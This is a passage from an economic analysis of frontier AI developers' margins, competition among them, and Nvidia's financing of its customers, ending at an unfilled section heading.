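Now suppose competition forces the developer to cut its prices by 60%, and it sells the same number of tokens. Sales fall to $60 billion while computing still costs $100 billion, so the developer loses $40 billion. Its income from inference no longer covers the cost of training, which hasn't changed.

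A fall in demand would do less damage than a price war. If customers wanted 60% fewer tokens at the old price, the developer would also lose $40 billion, but it would need only $20 billion of computing to serve them and could use the other $80 billion to train a better model. After a price war, its chips would be as busy as before, so it would have no spare computing to offset the loss.

Tokens can also become cheaper without hurting the developer, as long as its margin doesn't shrink. If software doubles the output of each chip, the price per token halves and customers buy twice as many tokens, then sales stay at $150 billion and inference still costs $50 billion, so the margin is unchanged.

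Leaving aside salaries and other expenses, a developer breaks even when its sales equal its whole computing bill. The part of sales left after paying for inference then just covers training, so:

inference gross margin needed = training's share of computing costs

In Amodei's example, the developer needs a margin of 50% and has a margin of 67%. Dylan Patel put the real split at about 60% for research and training and 40% for inference in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. At that split, a developer needs a margin of 60%.

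Developers can train less, but only within limits. Amodei said a company that stopped training would soon lose its customers to better models, and one that only trained would have no revenue to help it raise money. He also thinks extra training brings diminishing returns. Raising the training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion buys only 1.4 times as much computing, and the extra $20 billion might do more good spent on inference or engineers.

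Dylan Patel expects the opposite, that developers will move computing from inference to research as their models get better at research. He thinks Anthropic had already begun to do so by August. If he is right, developers will need still higher margins to break even.

Cheap inference lowers the cost of reinforcement learning, a part of training in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of that work is the same as inference. But every developer gets this saving, and each will probably use it to train more.

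### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

A developer can lose money even if every model it makes is profitable. In another of Amodei's examples, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run. The model earns $2 billion over its life. But if the company spends $10 billion that year on training the next model, it loses $7 billion. It would break even if the next model cost $3 billion.

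Amodei expects these losses to end when training budgets stop multiplying. They must stop eventually, because computing was growing about threefold a year, while he thought AI might raise economic growth to 10 to 20%. Until that happens, profit depends heavily on forecasting. Developers order computing before they know how much their customers will want, so they make money if demand exceeds what they ordered and lose money if it falls short.

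Anthropic's 2026 results are close to break-even. The figures below come from its stock-market listing filings, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The computing costs are calculated from Sacra's ratios of revenue to computing expense.

| Billion dollars | Second quarter | Third quarter |
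|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which cost far more than computing under long contracts, and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The adjusted margin excludes the donation charges and share-based pay.

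Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Nolan. This is a sign of competition, but the amount is small compared with the $4.3 billion rise in computing costs. Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion in nine months is a poor measure of how its business is doing, since $94 billion of it came from revaluing notes and other financing instruments.

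If Dylan Patel's split applies to the third quarter, Anthropic would have spent $3.9 billion on inference and $5.9 billion on research and training, for a gross margin on inference of about 77%. This is rough because Anthropic may divide its computing differently, but it is close to other figures. SemiAnalysis had estimated about 70%, and Dylan Patel told Sequoia that tokens from the Opus 4.8 model earned a gross margin of over 80% at list price. By this estimate, research and training took about 35% of Anthropic's revenue, contrary to Evans's claim in July that training cost developers far more than their revenue.

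Investors' money has so far served mostly as a reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its reserves. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, and AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of it is due within 12 months. That $70 billion is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments.

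Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no such promise and can leave at any time. If competition had cut Anthropic's prices by 60%, as in the altered version of Amodei's example, its third-quarter revenue would have been $6.8 billion, about $3 billion less than its computing bill alone. Its $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit could cover such a shortfall for some years at the third quarter's scale, but not at the scale it has committed to.

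Less is public about OpenAI, which Parekh expects to list on the stock market in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft. Its inference income therefore fell far short of paying for its training that year. Revenue has grown a great deal since, and Dylan Patel said in August that OpenAI might make a profit in the third quarter of 2026.

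### Why a few sellers can keep a margin

Amodei expects AI to have "three, maybe four" leading developers. He compares it to cloud computing, which has few companies because entering takes enormous capital and expertise. An investor with $100 billion would have to bet that a newcomer could learn everything the established companies know. Even if the newcomer did, its arrival would lower every company's profits, including its own. Amodei sees no effect in AI like the one that pushes social networks towards monopoly, where people join the network their friends use.

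Three companies might not make any profit, though. In Bertrand competition, firms with identical products choose their prices, and each can serve every customer. Even with only two firms, either can win the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls to the cost of production and neither can recover what it spent on training.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) thought the market was close to this. Leading developers' best models had similar scores, and many observers said the developers' prices in 2024 barely covered their variable costs.

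Amodei thinks Cournot competition is a better description. In this model, from the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price adjusts until customers buy all of it. A firm that produces more also lowers the price of everything it already sells, which gives it a reason to stop early. With n equal firms:

gross margin = 1 ÷ (n × elasticity)

In a market with three equal-sized firms and a demand elasticity of 1.5, a firm that raises its output by 3% raises total output by 1%, and the price falls by about 0.67%. The firm's revenue rises by about 2.33% and its costs by 3%. At a margin of 22%, the extra revenue equals the extra cost, so the firm has no reason to expand further.

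The last column below shows how much training each firm could then afford if, as in Amodei's example, it spent $50 billion on inference.

| Equal firms | Gross margin at an elasticity of 1.5 | Training each could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | $100 billion |
| 2 | 33% | $25 billion |
| 3 | 22% | $14 billion |
| 4 | 17% | $10 billion |
| 5 | 13% | $8 billion |

Amodei is right that margins need not fall to zero, but with three firms they could easily fall too low to pay for $50 billion of training. For three firms to earn the 67% margin in his example, the price elasticity of demand would have to be 0.5, and weak evidence from token sales suggests it is above 1.

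Anthropic's actual margin is also much higher than this model predicts. The gap probably comes partly from a shortage of computing power and partly from differences between AI models. Amodei gave these differences as a reason to expect better margins in AI than in cloud computing. He said, for example, that models are good at different kinds of coding and have different styles.

### Computing reserved in advance

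Cournot's model can apply to firms that set prices as well as quantities, as AI developers do. In a 1983 model by the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman, two firms first decide how much capacity to build and then compete on price. Under certain assumptions about demand and about which customers get the cheaper product, the firms charge the same prices as in Cournot's model, because neither builds enough to serve the whole market.

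Price cuts are attractive only to developers with spare capacity. Suppose three developers can each serve 100 customers, and 300 customers will pay $10 each. A developer that cuts its price to $9 can't serve anyone new, so its revenue falls from $1,000 to $900. If it had room for another 100 customers, the same cut could win them from its rivals and raise its revenue to $1,800.

Developers reserve computing capacity years ahead, and in 2026 they had little to spare. In a glut, the same contracts could intensify price competition. A developer owes rent on its chips whether or not it uses them, so producing another token on an idle chip costs it almost nothing. It could gain by selling that token for far less than the full cost, including rent.

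Developers can use idle inference chips for training. DeepSeek, for example, moves servers to research when demand falls at night. As long as more training is still useful to them, developers therefore have less reason than independent hosts to sell spare capacity at whatever price they can get.

### Training costs and the number of developers

Economists can extend Cournot's model to estimate how many firms a market has room for. If demand is a straight line, each of n firms earns the following before paying for training:

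profit per firm = M ÷ (n + 1)²

M stands for the size of the market. It rises with the number of customers and with the gap between what they would pay for tokens and what the tokens cost to produce. New firms enter until this profit only just covers the yearly cost of training, F, so n + 1 is the square root of M ÷ F. If M is $800 billion:

| Yearly training cost per developer | n + 1 | Developers |
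|---|---|---|
| $12.5 billion | 8 | 7 |
| $50 billion | 4 | 3 |
| $200 billion | 2 | 1 |

Each time the cost of training quadruples, n + 1 halves. But if M, the size of the market, also quadruples, the number of developers stays the same. Higher training costs therefore reduce the number of developers only if costs grow faster than the market. Anthropic's revenue, which is part of that market, has been growing very fast.

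How cheap inference affects the number of developers depends on why it is cheap. Suppose customers would pay up to $10 for some quantity of tokens and the production cost falls from $2 to $1. The gap between the two widens from $8 to $9, which makes M about 27% larger, but that is not enough to support a fourth developer at $50 billion each. If tokens are instead cheap because identical models compete only on price, as in Bertrand's model, at most one developer can pay for its training from sales, so fierce price competition could reduce the number of developers.

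### What a newcomer has to pay for

A single training run is a small part of the cost of being a frontier developer. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and spending on such runs had been tripling every year. At that rate, a run in early 2026 would have cost over $1 billion.

Dylan Patel estimates that pre-training Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took under 200 megawatts of computing for about two months. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. At his price of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, pre-training cost no more than $500 million, not counting the reinforcement learning that followed.

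Patel says a typical developer uses 50% of its computing to test ideas, such as new model designs and mixtures of data, 10% to produce the models it releases and 40% for inference. For Anthropic's third quarter, that would be about $4.9 billion on testing ideas and $1 billion on producing models.

A newcomer that already knew which experiments would succeed could avoid much of this cost. That may help explain how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got a model into the top three of a popular leaderboard within 17 months of its founding in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra take xAI's rise as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market, but Musk could spend far more than most founders. xAI has since become part of SpaceX.

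Several start-ups have stopped competing to build frontier models. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy", since the buyer gets the team without buying the company.

As of July, Evans still counted a mid-single-digit number of frontier developers, more than Amodei's three or four. Du estimates that the market's HHI was 2,086 in early 2026, roughly what it would be with five firms of equal size.

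### Outbidding rivals for computing

In a shortage, high margins help a developer get more computing. Dylan Patel told Sequoia that a developer with a 75% gross margin could pay double for its chips and still have a 50% margin. On $100 of sales, its computing would cost $50 instead of $25. On the same sales, a host with a 45% margin would pay $110 instead of $55 and lose money on every token.

By August, he said, Anthropic was earning as much as $50 million a year from each megawatt it used for inference, while a megawatt normally cost $10 million to $15 million. Few other companies could earn enough to outbid it. The extra computing lets it train better models, which may keep its margins high and help it outbid them again.

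Outbidding others is expensive, as the third-quarter loss shows. It also benefits the owners of computing, who can charge a desperate developer much more than their costs. Patel still expects most computing to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt until at least the end of 2027, because few builders can afford to wait for a better price the way SpaceX did.

High rents can also lead a weaker developer to leave the frontier. If a company earns $15 billion a year by running its own model on a gigawatt of chips, and Anthropic offers $25 billion to rent them, the company would earn more by renting them out. Patel says SpaceX and Meta now face this choice.

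### Who uses the world's computing

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so counting only the chips they own would understate their share of computing. Patel counts all the computing each developer uses, whoever owns it. He estimates that each had about two gigawatts at the start of 2026 and would have more than five by the end of the year. He expects the two to take 40 to 50% of the computing added in 2027, and thinks they would need 70 to 80% of what is added in 2028 to reach a combined 100 gigawatts.

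Those estimates, with his figures for the whole world, imply roughly the following:

| End of year | World, gigawatts | OpenAI and Anthropic, gigawatts | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 80 | 10 | 13% |
| 2027 | 130 | 33 | 25% |
| 2028 | 200 | 85 | 43% |

Even on these aggressive assumptions, the two would have less than half of the world's computing by 2028, measured by power. Patel's claim that they will have most of it depends on their chips being newer and doing more work per watt, and on other companies being willing to sell. He doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would give up so much, and thinks prices would have to rise to $25 million or more per megawatt.

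His figures are also not entirely consistent. He says the two developers took about 30% of the 30 gigawatts added in 2026, or about nine gigawatts, but if each grew from two gigawatts to five, they added only six between them. He does say "above 5", so their combined growth could be higher.

### How long a lead lasts

Dwarkesh Patel argued to Amodei that a developer profits only while its model is better than the alternatives. He said a developer that stopped training would make money for two months and then lose its margin. Profits would therefore last only as long as AI kept improving. Amodei disagreed, citing the cost of entering the market and the differences between models.

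In his earlier example, the model cost $1 billion to train and earned $3 billion in a year after paying for inference, or $250 million a month. If a free copy of equal quality removes the margin after four months, the developer only just recovers the training cost. If the model had cost $3 billion to train, the developer would need a lead of a full year to recover that cost at the same income.

Open-weight developers have been close behind the frontier for years. The original GPT-4 came out in March 2023. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above it on a leaderboard based on users' votes, and several of those models were free to download. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 scored 1,267 and OpenAI's best model scored 1,340. By the leaderboard's formula, users would have preferred Llama's answer to that model's about 40% of the time. Meta has since abandoned Llama, and the best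 open-weight models, which are some months behind the frontier, now come from China.

The Chinese developers manage this with little computing power. Dylan Patel estimates that most of the leading ones have 100 to 200 megawatts each, perhaps a thirtieth of what Anthropic has. If most of a frontier developer's computing goes on experiments, a follower can save a lot of computing by learning from the results. But the follower then depends on someone else paying for the experiments, and it may fall further behind if the leaders keep their results secret.

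A developer earns little from a better model if it can't sell it. In August, Patel noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models for safety reasons, which gave cheaper models time to catch up with the ones on sale. He thought this could stop the two companies' revenue per megawatt from growing and keep them from outbidding everyone else.

### If AI learns to build AI

Amodei raised another objection to his own forecast: if AI models could do all the work of producing new models, the expertise that keeps newcomers out would be available to anyone. He thought this would make the whole economy more competitive, not only AI, but that it was a long way off.

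It may be closer than he suggested. Rijo reports that Anthropic said in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan in the filing, and says it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

Automated research would not necessarily help newcomers, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. If AI made skilled researchers cheap, newcomers would mainly lack computing power, and the largest developers have the most of it. Those developers could also keep their best models for internal use. Dylan Patel points out that a six-month lead would be worth more if progress became faster. Newcomers would gain most if automated researchers found ways to train good models with far less computing power and those methods spread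 quickly.

### Developers with other sources of income

In the version of Amodei's example where the developer loses $40 billion a year, it would need money from elsewhere to continue. Investors and chip suppliers can provide it for a while. Google, Meta and SpaceX can also draw on their other businesses.

A company with other sources of income may have good reasons to train models that make no profit. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give Llama away because it earns its money from advertising, and because free models helped people make content for its social networks. Meta can also use AI to choose which advertisements people see, and Google can use Gemini in its search engine and office software. If token prices fell to the cost of inference, these companies would lose one source of income, while Anthropic would lose nearly all of its income.

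Their resources are also limited. Patel told Sequoia that Google decided to raise money from investors despite large profits and a stake in SpaceX worth about $100 billion. When Meta announced plans to raise money, its share price fell. Shareholders may also ask why a company trains its own model when it could buy tokens from someone else, and that question becomes harder to answer as tokens get cheaper.

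Patel calls Meta and SpaceX the only plausible candidates for third place behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This oddly omits Google, which has its own chips, a large cloud business and a frontier model. Google may be the developer best able to survive a long price war, because it doesn't pay an outside chip designer's full margin on most of its computing and doesn't need Gemini to make a profit on every token.

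## How chip suppliers finance their customers

Frontier developers without another business to fund them need outside money, and much of it has come from the companies that sell them chips and computing. A supplier can buy shares in its customer or give the customer shares in itself. It can also promise to rent capacity that the customer can't sell, or to cover the customer's rent if it defaults.

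| Supplier and customer | What the supplier promised | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025 | Up to $100 billion for shares | In stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts; never became binding |
| Nvidia and OpenAI, February 2026 | $30 billion for shares | Part of a $110 billion funding round |
| Nvidia and Microsoft in Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $10 billion and $5 billion for shares | Anthropic also agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing |
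| Amazon in Anthropic, April 2026 | $5 billion for shares, then up to $20 billion | Later money depends on commercial milestones |
| Google in Anthropic, April 2026 | $10 billion for shares, then up to $30 billion | Later money depends on performance targets |
| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | Up to 160 million AMD shares, almost free | OpenAI buys 6 gigawatts, and AMD's share price reaches set targets |
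| AMD and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion of investment | Released as Anthropic buys 2 gigawatts |
| Nvidia and CoreWeave, September 2025 | To buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity | Only what CoreWeave can't sell to others |
| Google and Anthropic's data centres | To cover lease payments | Only if the tenant can't pay |
| Nvidia and OpenAI's Ohio data centre, August 2026 | Up to $105 billion of lease and power payments | Only after certain defaults by the tenant |

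### Buying a customer's shares

Nvidia's $100 billion deal with OpenAI was a nonbinding letter of intent. Nvidia would have invested as each gigawatt of its systems went into service. NewStreet Research estimated that every $10 billion invested would bring Nvidia $35 billion in chip sales or lease payments (cited in Kahn, 2025, *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*). The companies never completed the deal, and Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead.

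An investment like this gives the developer a discount on chips only if the supplier pays more for the shares than they are worth. Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares worth $10 billion, and the developer spends the money on chips that cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia earns its usual $7.5 billion of gross profit and owns $10 billion of shares. The developer has paid full price, because its earlier owners gave up a $10 billion stake to get the money. If the shares were worth only $6 billion, Nvidia would have overpaid by $4 billion, and the developer would in effect have bought its chips at 40% off.

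It is hard to tell whether the price was fair. Amazon and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought OpenAI shares in the same round at the same valuation, which is some evidence that the price was fair. But Amazon also sells computing to OpenAI, and a SoftBank company is developing OpenAI's data centre in Ohio, so neither was disinterested.

If the developer fails and its shares become worthless, Nvidia's loss depends on whether another customer would have bought the chips. When chips are plentiful and the developer could not have bought any without Nvidia's money, Nvidia loses only the $2.5 billion it spent making them. In a shortage, another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same chips, so Nvidia loses the full $10 billion. Investing in customers therefore costs Nvidia least when demand is weak, but customers are also most likely to fail then.

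Amazon and Google can likewise expect much of their investment in Anthropic to come back as payments for computing. But Anthropic has promised to pay them far more than they have promised to invest. Amazon has promised at most $25 billion in new investment, less than a quarter of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon by 2036. Anthropic must get the rest from customers and other investors.

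AMD's promise to Anthropic is closer to Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI, since AMD releases the money as Anthropic buys chips. The money works out at $2.5 billion per gigawatt. If AMD receives shares at a fair price, this isn't a discount either, but it gives Anthropic a reason to complete the purchases.

### AMD's warrants

AMD has given OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. It earns this right in stages as it buys chips, and AMD's share price must also reach rising targets, up to $600. Because OpenAI pays almost nothing for the shares, the warrants are a rebate on the chips, and American accounting rules require AMD to deduct the warrants' value from its revenue.

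The warrants come to 26.7 million shares per gigawatt if spread evenly over 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI's cost figures imply that servers for one gigawatt of Nvidia chips cost about $21 billion. The table shows how large the rebate would be if AMD charged the same.

| AMD share price | Value of warrants per gigawatt | Share of a $21 billion purchase |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $5.3 billion | 25% |
| $400 | $10.7 billion | 51% |
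| $600 | $16 billion | 76% |

The first row overstates what OpenAI would get if AMD's shares stayed at $200, because OpenAI could not earn the warrants with higher price targets. At $600 a share, OpenAI would get most of its money back. AMD's accounts would show a much smaller rebate, because AMD values the warrants as of the date it granted them.

AMD's other shareholders pay for the rebate, because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. But AMD's shares rose by almost a quarter on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently expected the new business to be worth more than the shares AMD was giving away. AMD takes little risk, since OpenAI earns no further warrants if it stops buying chips.

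For OpenAI, the rebate comes late and its size is uncertain. A developer short of cash can't pay for this year's chips with warrants it will earn in three years, though it may be able to borrow against warrants it has already earned.

### Renting back unsold capacity

Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave is a backstop. If CoreWeave can't find customers for some of its computing capacity before April 2032, Nvidia must buy what is left. Nvidia has since made similar arrangements with other neoclouds, which it calls AI clouds. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on 26 July lists these commitments at $36 billion.

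Under these agreements, the neocloud buys Nvidia's systems and Nvidia commits to rent capacity from it. The neocloud can take capacity back at any time if another customer will pay more, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. In some cases, Nvidia then receives a share of the revenue.

Suppose Nvidia agrees to rent a chip from a neocloud for $8 an hour whenever the neocloud has no better offer. If the market price is $10, the neocloud rents the chip to someone else and keeps most of the benefit of the higher price, and Nvidia pays nothing. If the market price falls to $5, the neocloud rents the chip to Nvidia, which loses $3 an hour by paying more than the market price. Lenders know the chip will bring in at least $8 an hour, so they can safely lend more against it.

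Nvidia can use some of this capacity for its own research, so not every payment is a loss. But a supplier could use such a deal to hide a subsidy. Kahn cites a report that Nvidia agreed in summer 2025 to rent about 10,000 of its own chips from Lambda, a neocloud, for $1.3 billion over four years. That is about $3.70 per chip per hour, compared with $1.70 for an H100 that October. Newer chips or extra services could explain the difference. If they don't, Nvidia was helping Lambda pay for the chips it had bought.

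### Guarantees and interest rates

A guarantee makes borrowing cheaper for the customer without giving it any money. Kahn reports that start-ups building data centres have paid interest of up to 15%, while a company like Microsoft might pay 6 to 9%. Nvidia's support has brought OpenAI's and CoreWeave's interest rates down towards Microsoft's level. An analyst he quotes compared this to parents co-signing a mortgage.

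Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion to build a data centre and repays it in equal yearly amounts over 20 years. At 15% interest, it pays $1.6 billion a year. A guarantee that cuts the rate to 8% reduces the payment to $1.02 billion, a saving of 36%.

The guarantor now bears the risk that the borrower will fail. If there is a 3% chance of default each year and the guarantor would lose half of the loan, its expected loss in the first year is about $150 million. The developer saves $580 million, so both companies can be better off if the guarantor gets enough business in return. The saving is larger than the expected loss partly because a bank that knows little about AI charges extra for uncertainty. Nvidia knows who wants computing capacity and could probably find another tenant sooner than a bank could.

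Google has used guarantees to help Anthropic get data centres. In December 2025 the data-centre company Hut 8 leased 245 megawatts of capacity in Louisiana to the cloud company Fluidstack, which would use it to serve Anthropic. The lease was worth about $7 billion over 15 years, and Google promised to cover the payments if Fluidstack couldn't. Hut 8 could then borrow based on Google's credit instead of Fluidstack's.

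Nvidia had made only small guarantees of this kind before the Ohio deal. By July 2026 it was covering up to $3.5 billion of neoclouds' data-centre leases, for terms of five to seven years. The neoclouds had put $712 million in escrow, so they would bear about the first fifth of any loss.

### The Ohio data centre

In July 2026 Nvidia was considering much larger financing for OpenAI. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* cites reports that it might guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI's data centre in southern Ohio and separately finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning, and the cost of insuring its bonds against default rose sharply.

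The deal Nvidia signed in August was less than half as large. It guarantees up to $105 billion of payments on about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. SB Energy, part of SoftBank, will build the capacity and lease it to an OpenAI affiliate. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts, which would add about $94 billion at the same rate. The commitments Nvidia published later in August did not include a $350 billion plan to finance chips.

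SB Energy will build the site in nine phases and expects to finish the first in the fiscal year that begins in early 2028. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for its phase starts, and it should shrink over the 20 years of the lease. Nvidia has to pay only after certain defaults by the tenant, and then only defined portions of the lease and power payments. In return, the site will use Nvidia's systems exclusively, with limited exceptions.

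The cap works out to $24.7 billion per gigawatt, or about $1.2 billion a year over 20 years. 22V Research estimated about $2 billion per gigawatt a year for a building with power but no computers. Nvidia therefore seems to be guaranteeing a little over half of the likely rent, while SB Energy and its lenders keep some of the risk.

The cap for the whole site averages a little over $5 billion a year. If OpenAI defaulted and nobody else wanted the buildings, Nvidia could easily afford that amount out of its current profits, as long as it could pay on the lease's schedule. Paying the full $105 billion at once would take about five months of profit at the latest quarter's rate.

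The guarantee ends early if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating, at which point it would no longer need the help. Nvidia's support will therefore last longest if OpenAI's finances stay weak. If demand for AI falls far enough for OpenAI to default, Nvidia is also likely to be much less profitable than it is now.

### Separating customers from suppliers

Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion as of October. Most of that is for parts and manufacturing capacity that Nvidia has agreed to buy for its own products, rather than for financing customers. The July filing gives a detailed breakdown.

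| Nvidia's commitments, July 2026 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Supply and manufacturing capacity | 279 |
| Cloud services, leases and equipment for its own use | 62 |
| Equity investments it has promised to make | 25 |
| Capacity it will rent from neoclouds if nobody else does | 36 |
| Data-centre leases it expects to pass to other companies | 20 |
| Guarantees, including Ohio | 108.5 |
| **Total** | **530.5** |

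The last four items, about $190 billion or 36% of the total, are mainly support for customers. This division is approximate because some of the equity will go to companies that aren't customers, and some of the cloud services Nvidia rents for its own research come from companies that buy its chips.

The $20 billion of leases put Nvidia at more risk than a guarantee of the same size. Nvidia signed them itself, for terms of about 15 years, and expects to reassign them. If it can't find another company to take over a lease, it must pay the rent even if no customer has defaulted.

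By October, Nvidia's supply commitments had risen to $390 billion. Its guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Adding both increases to July's total gives about $651 billion, which is more than Shilov's $540 billion. Shilov's figure probably excludes the guarantees, because the total without them is about $533 billion.

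The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes Nvidia as "something of a central bank" for neoclouds. The amount in the title is close to the $164.5 billion total of July's guarantees, leases for others and neocloud commitments. If The Information counted the same items, almost two thirds of the money supports OpenAI's site in Ohio rather than a neocloud.

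These totals are not forecasts of losses. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not had to pay anything under its guarantees. But most of them could not have required payment by then, because the Ohio buildings don't exist yet.

In addition to these commitments, Nvidia held shares worth about $99 billion in July, up from $40 billion in January. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in those six months, and rising prices accounted for much of the remaining increase. The $99 billion includes shares in companies that aren't big customers, such as Intel.

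### How much revenue depends on financed customers

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales to the customers it finances, but its accounts give some idea of how much of its revenue could be its own money coming back. In the first half of its fiscal year, it spent $42.4 billion on shares, equal to 24% of its $177.8 billion revenue. A year earlier, it had spent $1.2 billion, or 1.4% of revenue. If every company that sold shares to Nvidia had immediately spent all the money on Nvidia's chips, that 24% of revenue would have been Nvidia's own money. The real share must be lower, because some of these companies buy few chips and the others also have salaries and other suppliers to pay.

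Customers that have received some form of help from Nvidia account for a larger share of its revenue than the help itself pays for, since they also spend money from elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August that AI developers would account for about a quarter of the company's business the following year. Nvidia has invested in the two largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the October quarter, data-centre customers other than hyperscalers accounted for 41% of Nvidia's revenue. This group includes the neoclouds that Nvidia supports and many businesses that it doesn't.

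A rough estimate is that a quarter to two fifths of Nvidia's revenue comes from customers it has financed in some way. Counting the chips that developers get through hyperscalers would raise the share, and excluding the developers and neoclouds that Nvidia hasn't financed would lower it.

Much less revenue would disappear if the financing stopped, because in a shortage Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else. By Kress's August figures, supply would cover only about 85% of demand, so customers who made up 15% of demand could drop out without reducing Nvidia's sales. Those figures may overstate the shortage, in which case less demand could disappear before sales fell.

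Supplier financing matters most for companies that could not raise the money elsewhere. In October, *Huang* (Dina, 2026) cited a report that Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, an Australian neocloud that had just failed to list on the stock market. If Nvidia supports companies that other investors have turned down, more of its sales will depend on its own judgement of those companies. Kress said in November that Nvidia would remain selective about such deals.

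### The charge of circularity

Critics call these arrangements circular because money can leave Nvidia and return as revenue. For example, Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which rents computing from CoreWeave. CoreWeave buys its chips from Nvidia, which also owns some of CoreWeave's shares. Kahn worries that such deals give investors an inflated impression of the demand for AI. He adds that the connections are hard to trace, partly because Nvidia doesn't have to report deals that are individually too small to matter to a company of its size.

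Kahn argues that all of Nvidia's investment in CoreWeave has come back as revenue. By his figures, CoreWeave had spent about $7.5 billion on Nvidia's chips by September 2025, while Nvidia's stake was worth about $3 billion at the market price. Most of the money must therefore have come from lenders, other investors and CoreWeave's own customers.

The charge is serious because telecoms equipment makers did something similar in the 1990s. Nortel, Lucent and Cisco lent young telephone companies the money to buy network equipment from them. A manufacturer that lent a customer $100 million could report $100 million of sales immediately, although it had not yet received any outside money. If the customer failed, the manufacturer lost both the loan and future orders. Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one such customer, Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001.

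By then the industry had installed far more fibre-optic cable and switching equipment than anyone needed. Many customers failed, and Kahn reports that the network equipment businesses lost more than 90% of their value over the following decade. Bad loans were only part of the cause, since customers who had paid cash also stopped buying.

Some companies went further, including Global Crossing, which owned fibre-optic networks. It bought services from other companies that agreed to buy the same value of services from it, often just before the end of a quarter. Both sides could then report more revenue, though neither had gained anything. Nvidia's deals can also make sales look healthier than they are, but unlike Global Crossing's, they have real buyers, who use the chips Nvidia delivers to produce tokens.

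For a rough comparison of scale, Kahn reports that Cisco's and Nortel's financing of their customers exceeded 10% of their annual revenue just before the telecoms bubble burst. For the five largest equipment makers, customer financing exceeded 123% of combined earnings.

| | Share of annual revenue | Share of annual earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Nortel | over 10% | |
| Five largest telecoms equipment makers | | over 123% |
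| Nvidia, promised support for customers | 49% | 79% |
| Nvidia, including shares it already owns | 75% | 121% |

Nvidia's rows use its July commitments and four times its revenue and net income for that quarter. Its exposure is much larger relative to revenue than Cisco's and Nortel's was. Relative to earnings, it is close to the telecoms figure if its shareholdings are included and well below it if they aren't. Nvidia compares better on earnings because its net income is over 60% of its revenue, so it can absorb losses that would have ruined an equipment maker with thin margins.

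The comparison still makes Nvidia's position look worse than it is, because the telecoms companies had mostly lent money, while most of Nvidia's exposure is promises that may never cost it anything. Nvidia also owns shares in public companies that it could sell, though most can't be sold until restrictions expire, and a large sale would lower their price.

### Ordinary vendor finance?

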